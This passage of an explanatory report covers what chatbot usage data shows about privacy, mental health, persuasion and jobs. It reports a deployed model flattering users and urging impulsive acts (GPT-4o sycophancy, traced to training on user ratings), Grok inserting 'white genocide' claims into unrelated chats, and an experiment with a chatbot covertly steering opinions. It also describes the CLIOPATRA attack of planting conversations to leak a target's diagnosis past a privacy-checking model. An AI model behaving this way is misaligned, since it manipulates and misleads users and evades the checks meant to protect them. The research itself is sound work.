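Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google Research used these properties to build *URANIA*, a differentially private alternative to Clio. Like Clio, Urania summarises and embeds each conversation, but it then adds noise to k-means so that any one conversation has little influence on the cluster centres. It counts the conversations nearest to each centre, adds noise to the counts and drops clusters whose noisy counts are too low.

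For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of the summaries and picks up to five keywords for each summary from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often each keyword occurs, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common keywords. A model then writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone.

The woman's conversation might contribute "health", "medication" and "family". Her mother's name could not appear in the result unless it was on the list. Liu and colleagues build the list either from public conversations or with a differentially private method, so that the list does not reveal private details. But if it had no word for drug interactions, the description could not show that people were asking about them.

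The total privacy budget is the sum of the budgets for the clustering, the cluster sizes and the keywords, plus any used to make the list. The privacy guarantee holds even if a model fails to remove names as instructed.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared it with a simplified copy of Clio. The table shows the share of topics identified by the copy that also appeared in Urania's summaries.

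| Total privacy budget (ε) | Topics preserved |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Most of the loss comes from the noise, since Urania preserved 91% of topics when it used keywords without noise. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to about 300 at ε = 5. Even ε = 5 is a weak privacy guarantee, because it lets one conversation change the probability of a result by a factor of almost 150.

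The summaries that remained were often vague. The simplified copy of Clio put a conversation about whether the assistant spoke Russian under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model comparing pairs of summaries chose Urania's between 62% and 70% of the time, but Liu and colleagues suspect that the missing detail would bother people more.

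More data can make the trade-off easier, because the noise stays the same size as the counts grow. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million real conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to create or edit images. The study obtained about 800 clusters within a total privacy budget of 0.04, far stricter than any setting in the original tests. However, the researchers chose five broad kinds of use, removed conversations that were hard to categorise and dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. The study therefore shows that Urania can describe popular uses at scale, but leaves open whether it can find rare ones.

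Urania's guarantee also covers one conversation at a time. If the woman had 100 conversations in the data, a budget of 0.04 for each would add up to 4, or a factor of about 55. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes a system that limits each person's total contribution before adding noise. The system measures a fixed list of concepts instead of forming new clusters each time, so analysts can compare one month with the next. That would help track slow changes in people's habits, but a fixed list cannot reveal a use that nobody expected. Razeghi tested the system on consumer complaints and reviews, not on chatbot conversations.

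Differential privacy does not stop employees or hackers from reading the original conversations. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that addresses this by also processing data inside secure hardware. Outsiders can inspect the system to confirm that it runs only approved computations.

### The CLIOPATRA study

Liu and colleagues tried a simple attack on their copy of Clio, and it did only slightly better than chance. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) later showed that a more determined attacker could do much better. Kairouz had also helped create Urania, the main alternative to Clio.

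The team built a local copy of Anthropic's system to attack instead of the live one, and mixed synthetic medical chats into a public collection of real conversations. The attacker tried to learn the target's disease from the published cluster descriptions. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data.

In the worst case, where a copy of Clio ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, the attack recovered the disease from 65% of the chats, and its answers were almost always correct. Guessing from the known facts alone was right 22% of the time. With Anthropic's own Claude models, for which Clio's instructions were written, the attack gave an answer for 17% of the chats, and every answer was correct.

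These tests used only about 1,000 conversations, far fewer than a typical Clio study. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the figure fell to 2%, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Annamalai and colleagues argue that a privacy system must protect every user, not just the average one. In a study of 250,000 conversations, even a very low rate could affect some people if an attacker targeted them.

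In a further test, Clio's final safeguard, a model that checks cluster descriptions, flagged none of the 163 that revealed a target's disease. The reasoning it produced was often that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender were common details. But a description of a 60-year-old woman with a particular illness can reveal her diagnosis to someone who already knows most of her story.

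The team also attacked a version of Urania with a very loose privacy budget of 25. The noise sometimes produced the wrong disease, so only 15% to 51% of the attacker's answers were correct, depending on the models. At a budget of 50, this rose to 58% to 100%. A formal guarantee therefore protects people only if the budget is small enough.

Annamalai and colleagues believe that similar tools at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google may have the same weakness, but did not attack those tools. OpenAI's system uses fixed labels and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users, which makes a private detail less likely to appear in a description.

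Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic. The company questioned how practical the attack would be but acknowledged the overall risk. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and restrictions on access to Clio.

Before Anthropic released the data from its pilot with outside researchers, the auditors at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to identify users from the finished cluster descriptions. Anthropic reported that the auditors could not identify anyone or find any other violation of its privacy rules. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, but not to any person who used it. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

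Anthropic also considered whether someone could plant conversations to expose a target, and judged this possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to act or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in the random sample and pass human review.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit does not rule out their attack. Outside researchers know a study's design in advance, and they or their acquaintances could plant conversations to suit it. Anthropic had considered outsiders who plant conversations and researchers with bad intentions, but not the two together. Clio's privacy would then depend mainly on how hard it is to insert enough conversations, perhaps millions. Annamalai and colleagues point to claims that malicious actors already operate on that scale.

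The auditors searched finished results for leaks and found none, which is good evidence about that particular release. CLIOPATRA examined an attack in which someone interferes with the data beforehand, which the auditors did not test.

### Privacy and rare cases

Minimum cluster sizes protect individuals but also limit what an assessor can see. If Clio samples n conversations and drops clusters with fewer than m, a pattern can form its own cluster only if its prevalence in the sample is at least m/n. With a million conversations and a minimum of 1,000, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. An analyst would need a billion conversations to expect 1,000 examples of a failure that occurs once in a million. Processing them would cost about $488,000 at the 2024 rate. Even then, k-means might assign the failures to clusters of ordinary conversations on the same subjects.

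Noise is less of a problem for a rare failure that still happens many times in total. If an analyst knows what to look for and counts 1,000 cases among a billion conversations, noise at ε = 1 will usually change the count by only one or two, but recognising each failure correctly is harder.

Differential privacy hides a single catastrophic case just as it hides Margaret's prescription. If one person seeks help with a biological weapon, the published result must be almost as likely as it would have been without that conversation.

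For safety work, Anthropic therefore switches off Clio's minimum cluster sizes and final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. This has helped them find networks of accounts that were misusing Claude together. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that even this version is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a harmful pattern is absent. For that, a company needs systems that check each conversation and people who review the ones those systems flag.

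Outside researchers see only the version with all the safeguards. Anthropic plans to increase the minimum cluster sizes, which will protect users better but make it harder for those researchers to notice an uncommon harm.

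## What has the data shown about users' mental health and opinions?

Companies and outside researchers have used post-deployment data to look for damage to users' mental health and manipulation of their political opinions, two harms that develop slowly. They now have rough estimates of how often people have conversations that could lead to such harm, but they know much less about the effects of those conversations.

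### The GPT-4o episode

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 13 May 2024 and adjusted its personality several times over the following year. In April 2025 it introduced a version that agreed with users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

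The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly ChatGPT users.

Post-deployment data contributed to the sycophancy. During training, OpenAI rewards a model for answers that score well on several signals. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

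OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users who got the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it released the update anyway. It later called this decision "the wrong call" and added such a test. Both the ratings and the trial had measured whether people enjoyed the answers, which is a poor guide to whether the answers were good for them.

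The company also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a priority.

### What Reddit users were posting

Outsiders could have foreseen that change. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT.

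The researchers drew the topics from the posts instead of choosing them in advance. They first turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers like those Clio uses. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that had to rebuild each embedding using only four of its 128 features. Because of this limit, each feature tends to capture something that many posts have in common, such as login problems. A language model read examples and named the features. The researchers set aside 42 features that were too general, too rare or about subjects such as image generation, and had a language model label every post for the other 86.

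For each feature, the team calculated the daily share of posts and smoothed it over 30 days. They then fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases:

λ(t) = β₀ + Σ γⱼ max(0, t − τⱼ).

Here λ(t) is the expected share on day t, β₀ is the starting share, τⱼ is the date of release j, and γⱼ is the change in slope on that date. To check that a slope change did not depend on a few posts, they repeated the fit on 100 random resamples and kept only the changes that appeared in at least half.

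The share of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares turned upwards when GPT-4o was released. On most other topics, people stopped asking how to use ChatGPT and started complaining when it did not work as they expected.

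The match with GPT-4o's release is weaker evidence than it looks. The trend line could change slope only on release dates, so a rise that began a few weeks later would probably still appear to start at the nearest release. OpenAI had also introduced a memory feature in April 2024. Dai and colleagues make no formal claim about cause.

A rise in these posts also does not necessarily mean a rise in harm. Of the posts about therapy that did not mention companionship, 20% told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

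### Could anyone have raised the alarm earlier?

To find out, Dai and colleagues built a monitoring method called PuLSE and ran it on the old posts in order, as if each day's posts had just arrived. PuLSE raises one alert when the current features describe new posts poorly and the analyst should retrain the autoencoder. This happened three times in the three years. It raises another when a topic the analyst has chosen to follow exceeds its past average by more than a set margin, here 5%.

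Checking every day makes a false alarm more likely. If an analyst runs an ordinary test with a 10% false-alarm rate on ten separate batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. PuLSE uses "anytime-valid" tests, which keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however long the monitoring lasts.

One standard way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets. The analyst starts with £1 and bets each day that the topic has grown, at odds that would be fair or worse if it had not. If W is the analyst's money after t days and the topic has not grown, then

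Pr(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α = 0.1, the analyst raises an alert when the £1 has become £10. If there is no real growth, the chance of ever reaching £10 is at most 10%.

The earliest alert for therapy came on 29 October 2024, five and a half months after GPT-4o's release and six months before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update. The features learned from the first 16 weeks of posts produced no alert because they captured the topic too poorly. Getting the alert on that date therefore depended on retraining the autoencoder at the right time, as well as following the right topic.

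The team also knew in 2026 that therapy mattered, but an analyst in 2024 would have had to pick it from dozens of topics. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, and few people would have thought that alert worth investigating.

OpenAI had already discussed emotional reliance in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, and the Washington Post published an article about AI therapy four days before the alert date. PuLSE would have added a measured trend when the press mostly reported individual stories. It would have given OpenAI a reason to test for sycophancy before releasing an update, though it could not have predicted the April update, which did not yet exist.

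### How unusual are Reddit users?

The posts came from 89,346 people, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Reddit users are more often young, male, white and educated than the general population. The typical person posted once, and about half of each day's posts came from people who had not posted there before, so a few enthusiasts did not dominate the forum. But people mostly post about what is new or upsetting, so a topic can grow on Reddit because more people do something, feel more strongly about it, or find it interesting because of the news.

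In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5. In the week after the release, 1,332 posts (27% of the total) were complaints about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 406 of these (30%) involved emotional attachment or support. By contrast, *How People Use ChatGPT*, published by OpenAI researchers the next month, reported that only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues.

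Dai and colleagues take the gap as some evidence that emotional use matters more to people than its frequency suggests. That is plausible, because losing a confidant gives people more reason to complain than losing a spell checker. But the gap would also appear if upset people were more likely to post.

The 1.9% is a share of messages, or 19 million in every billion. The share of *people* who have such conversations is probably higher, because someone who confides in ChatGPT once a week and uses it for work every day adds little to the 1.9%.

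### How many users show signs of distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) includes estimates for both people and messages. The internet ethicist Irina Raicu noted that the company's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The table uses that figure to turn shares into numbers of people.

| Possible sign in a conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
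|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.03% |

The rows can't be added together because some people show more than one sign. For suicide, the figure for messages includes vaguer signs that the figure for users leaves out.

As with rare topics in Clio, even a low error rate can badly distort these counts. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detection system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 0.063% of users correctly and 0.1% wrongly, so the company would report 0.16%, more than twice the true figure. About six in ten flags would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially, but it did not publish its system's error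 rates with them. The figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Even perfect counts would not show how much harm ChatGPT does. Many of the 1.2 million people in the second row would have been suicidal without a chatbot, and some may have told ChatGPT because they had nobody else to tell. If the conversations caused 1 in 1,000 of these people to attempt suicide and prevented 2 in 1,000 from doing so, ChatGPT would have prevented 1,200 more attempts than it caused. If the rates were reversed, it would have caused 1,200 more than it prevented, but OpenAI would still report the same 0.15%.

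The harm can be large even when the percentage is small. OpenAI calls these conversations "extremely rare", which is true as a share of traffic, but that share amounts to 560,000 people. The count also misses people whose condition worsens but who type nothing a detector would recognise.

How the model responds is more informative than how often users are in distress. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut undesirable responses by 65% both in mental health conversations and in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. It published these reductions for real traffic but not the rates before and after the update, so outsiders cannot calculate how many undesirable responses remained. Clinicians who judged the responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precise any such rate could be.

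### Conversations that could disempower people

Some conversations could harm a person who shows no sign of illness. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment". The term covers conversations that could lead people to believe false things about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. For example, a model might confirm a user's mistaken belief that his neighbours are spying on him.

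The researchers estimated that about 1 in 1,300 conversations has a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. They also found signs of severe vulnerability, a condition that could make such effects more likely, in about 1 in 300 conversations.

An overall average can hide higher rates of risk in particular subjects. Software development accounted for about 40% of the interactions but posed minimal risk, while the riskier subjects made up a smaller share. If a company started selling coding tools, its overall rate could fall even if the risk to people asking about their relationships stayed the same.

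"Potential" is an important qualification, because the researchers found fewer cases in which the user seemed to have adopted the false belief or acted on the advice. That count will miss some cases because the logs end when the person closes the app. It may also include false ones, since someone may thank the model for its advice and then ignore it.

The study also found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. This fits what happened with GPT-4o and is a reason to distrust user ratings as a measure of safety at any company.

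### What a randomised trial adds

Suppose heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users. The chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may talk to it more. The comparison mixes the two:

observed difference = effect of heavy use + difference that would have existed anyway.

If heavy chatbot users score 2.4 on a loneliness scale and light users score 2.0, but the heavy users would have scored 2.3 without the chatbot, then the chatbot caused only 0.1 of the 0.4 difference. The other 0.3 is a difference between the groups that the chatbot didn't cause. Usage data can't separate these two parts, however many conversations it contains. In a randomised trial, people are assigned a version of the chatbot by chance, so the second part is zero on average and any sizeable difference between the groups is probably an effect of the version they used.

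Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial, a collaboration between OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and reported it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly gave them text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and asked them to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

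The chatbot's design had modest, mixed effects. People who used a voice version at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but this advantage shrank among the heaviest users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence.

The trial's most widely repeated result is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it, so this result is a correlation and has the same weakness as usage data. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether having one makes people more or less lonely.

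Trials are also poor at detecting rare harms. If 0.07% of people develop a problem, a trial of 981 people would include fewer than one such person on average. Researchers would need about 34,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Only a developer could easily run a trial of that size, for instance by introducing a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first, but it could not ethically give people a version it believed to be dangerous.

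Randomisation also helps only with outcomes that someone measures, which is why OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic update missed the problem.

### How often do people ask about elections?

Manipulation of opinion is one of the four risks that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must always assess. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. This was clumsy, and people noticed at once. The greater worry is that a company could quietly instruct its chatbot to favour one side, which would push all its users in the same direction.

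A chatbot has the best chance of influencing someone's vote when that person asks it about voting. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used Anthropic Insights to analyse 250,000 American conversations on Claude.ai from one week in late September. The second column of figures converts its percentages into approximate numbers of conversations.

| Subject | Share | Conversations in the sample |
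|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

Only 25 conversations included requests for voting advice, so allowing for chance alone, the true share of such requests could be anywhere from about 0.006% to 0.015%. The range for rule-breaking requests is proportionally wider, from about 0.0006% to 0.005%.

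These are shares of conversations, and the share of voters who asked about the election could be much larger. If election questions were spread evenly across users, someone who had 50 conversations with Claude during the campaign would have a 23% chance of asking at least one. But a few people who follow politics closely probably ask many of them, which would lower the figure.

According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. In the weeks before the 2024 election, Anthropic put election-related activity at just over 1% of use across its products. Sampling only one ordinary week would have badly underestimated election-related use when voters were deciding.

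Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures, which get little publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Democratic voter in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican out of the final round of the mayoral election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent rather than another Democrat. A count of requests for voting advice would include that conversation, but it would not show whether she took the advice or would have voted the same way without it.

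### An experiment in covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured the effect directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The topic was universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. They chose it because few people hold firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money.

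For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version of the chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary version. At the end, some of those people had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), while a single conversation with open argument moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. Covert argument shifted support for the government paying everyone $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

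Part of the reason is that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income, and it did so in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it.

Rarity does not explain everything, though. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who encountered an argument against their view by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people actually reached:

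0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is still a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as others, but they did not change their minds more. A passing remark may persuade less than a sustained argument. The median covert conversation contained 54 words of argument about basic income, compared with 212 in the median open one.

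The comparison is somewhat unfair to the covert version because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas people in the covert group might have seen the argument weeks earlier. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, an effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations in three weeks. Among people whose chats had offered an opening in the last 24 hours of the main experiment, the covert effect was about 0.10. This suggests that fading explains part of the gap, though these people were not a random subset.

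The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to recommend it. But they used it about as much as everyone else, so any loss of business had not yet appeared.

### Combining exposure with effect

Velez and colleagues set their results beside Anthropic's September figures and argue that persuasive conversations are too rare in ordinary use for laboratory results to be a good guide to elections. The reasoning can be written as

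average shift among voters = share of voters reached × average shift among those reached.

If open persuasion moves people by 21 points but reaches only 1% of voters, the average shift across all voters is 0.21 points. If it reaches 20%, the average shift is 4.2 points, enough to decide many elections. A chatbot's persuasive power alone is therefore a poor measure of the danger to an election, which also depends on how many voters it reaches.

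Multiplying the 1-point covert effect by Anthropic's 0.51% would count the rarity of exposure twice, because the effect already includes people who never encountered the argument. The 0.51% is also a share of conversations, while the formula uses a share of voters, which Anthropic did not publish.

The effect was also measured in a different situation. Basic income was chosen as an easy case, and people are harder to sway on candidates they already know. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could train a model to be more persuasive or have it favour certain sources across many subjects. Neither Anthropic's figures nor the experiment is evidence about whether any company is doing this, although outsiders could look for it by regularly asking each chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers.

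The results suggest that methods like those tested are unlikely to cause a large, unnoticed shift in a prominent national contest. They are less reassuring about judicial races and ballot measures, where voters start with little information and more of them ask a chatbot to help them choose.

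## What has the data shown about jobs and dependence on a few models?

Businesses that adopt AI may hire fewer people and come to depend on the few companies that supply it. Researchers can track jobs fairly well using payroll records and government surveys. Dependence is harder to measure because very little public data links a business to the model and the host behind its software.

### How the Anthropic Economic Index classifies work

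Since early 2025, Anthropic has used Claude conversations to track what work people do with AI. Its Economic Index relies on Clio but matches conversations to a fixed list of tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. If someone asks for help finding a mistake in a company's accounts, Claude picks the O\*NET task that fits best. That task belongs to an occupation, in this case probably accountant.

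Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, also had Claude label how the person and the model worked together, which the Index sorts into five patterns. They combined these labels with the task labels to estimate how often people handed over a particular task and how often they stayed involved.

| Pattern | What the person does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task, such as translating a document | Automation |
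| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then asks for corrections | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check work already done | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |

The automation share is the fraction of conversations that are directive or feedback-loop, so it doesn't measure how many jobs are automated. A teacher who has Claude translate a letter to parents has automated one task but still does the rest of the job. Augmentation can also eliminate jobs if it lets one accountant do the work of two and the firm doesn't need the extra output.

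### The latest figures on tasks and countries

For its March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sampled a week of February traffic from Claude.ai and its API. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations. Across all of Anthropic's samples up to then, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations.

| Measure of concentration | February 2026 | Earlier figure |
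|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks, share of Claude.ai conversations | 19% | 24% (November 2025) |
| Ten most common tasks, share of API traffic | 33% | 28% (August 2025) |
| Top 20 countries, share of population-adjusted use | 48% | 45% |
| Top five US states, share of population-adjusted use | 24% | 30% (August 2025) |

The two rows on tasks moved in opposite directions. Claude.ai attracted more casual users with more varied requests, while requests through the API, which other companies' software uses, became more concentrated. A fault in how the model does one of those ten API tasks could therefore affect many products. Anthropic also found that API requests were far more likely to be directive, with less need for a person to check the result, and that many were for automated customer service.

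The 48% figure for 20 countries measures how unequal use is between countries, not the share of conversations that come from those 20. Anthropic divides each country's use by its working-age population before adding countries together, so a small country with heavy use counts as much as a large one. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) also found that countries with more use per person automated less, even after allowing for differences in their tasks.

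People also delegate more in some products than in others. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that when people wrote blog posts and articles with Claude, the median conversation in its chat and office products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

### What one company's customers cannot show

The Index assigns an occupation based on the task, which often doesn't match the user's actual job. Anthropic linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users and found that 23% were managers, although management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers were apparently using Claude for tasks associated with other occupations.

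Movement between products can also look like a change in the economy. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API, as programmers moved to Claude Code. Anthropic could see both the fall and the rise, but if the programmers had moved to a competitor's product, the Index would have shown a fall in coding even though people were coding with AI as much as before.

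The customers surveyed were also unusual. About 30% worked in computing or mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. More than a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year, but this is what heavy AI users expect, not a count of lost jobs.

The largest gap in the data is that the people most affected may be missing from it. For example, an employer's AI account contains no record of a graduate whom nobody hires. Surveys of users cannot fill this gap, so researchers have to look for these people in employment records.

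### The payroll study

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. It follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes the age, job title and base pay of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month.

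The researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI, using earlier ratings of each O\*NET task. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. An occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks, of which six count fully and eight count half, has an exposure of (6 + 4) ÷ 20, or 0.5. They then divided occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, and tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

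Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's main figure compares the two:

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.19.

Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. The actual decline was 11%, so reports of a "19% fall" overstate it. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so the study found no sign of widespread job losses. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

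The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, not because those already in these jobs became more likely to leave or be dismissed.

To look for a mechanism, the team used Economic Index data to compare occupations by how much of the related Claude use was automation. For each additional standard deviation of automation, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 10%, and the effect shrank with age. Augmentation was not associated with falling employment, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly higher employment. The result fits the idea that AI replaces junior tasks, but it shares the Index's weaknesses because it relies on labels assigned by Claude and on data from Claude's customers.

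The headline estimate has changed between versions, partly because the method has. The first version, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) raised to 16% in November. Both figures came from a statistical model that removed shocks affecting a whole firm. The 19% figure comes from the simpler comparison, which would have given 15% on the data available for the first version. By that simpler method, the gap widened from 15% to 19% in about a year. The firm-adjusted estimates were also sensitive to changes in how the team processed the data.

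### What else could explain the gap?

Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs that need a degree, and several other things happened to those jobs after 2020.

The pandemic favoured office work. By mid-2020, employment of young people in the most exposed jobs had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, returning the gap to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, and the other 17 came later.

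Interest rates rose from March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate hardly changed. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly captures effects on goods-producing industries. Tucker at the US Census Bureau separately found a 12.4% decline among 22-to-24-year-olds in exposed industries and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy, according to the summary in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026).

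**Remote work** may make firms less willing to train beginners. Accounting for remote work reduced the payroll estimate only slightly, from 18 to 15 percentage points. Other researchers used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work explained much more.

Adjusting for education changes the results most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap between the jobs most and least exposed to AI from 18 points to 9. In a second sample, it cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, and the 6-point gap could be due to chance. If graduates from the pandemic years were less well prepared, the smaller figures are more accurate. But AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge that degrees certify, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect and the larger figures are more accurate. The payroll data can't show which explanation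 is right.

A weak job market for beginners may also produce this pattern without AI. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) applied the same kind of exposure ranking to downturns that came before chatbots. They measured how far young people's employment fell in exposed industries compared with others, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. The recent result is equivalent to a fall of about 16%, compared with about 15% after the 2001 recession and about 18% after the 2008–2009 recession. But older workers in exposed industries also lost ground in those earlier downturns, and this time they apparently did not.

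Finally, ADP's customers are larger than typical employers and have more exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Changes in how the government weights its survey may account for part of the difference. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differed most for education, health and public administration. The payroll figures are therefore better evidence about white-collar industries than about the economy as a whole.

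### Studies that find little or no effect

If AI is the cause, firms that use it should have cut junior hiring more than firms that don't. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than 2% on the earnings or hours of people who used chatbots. They found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed jobs, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

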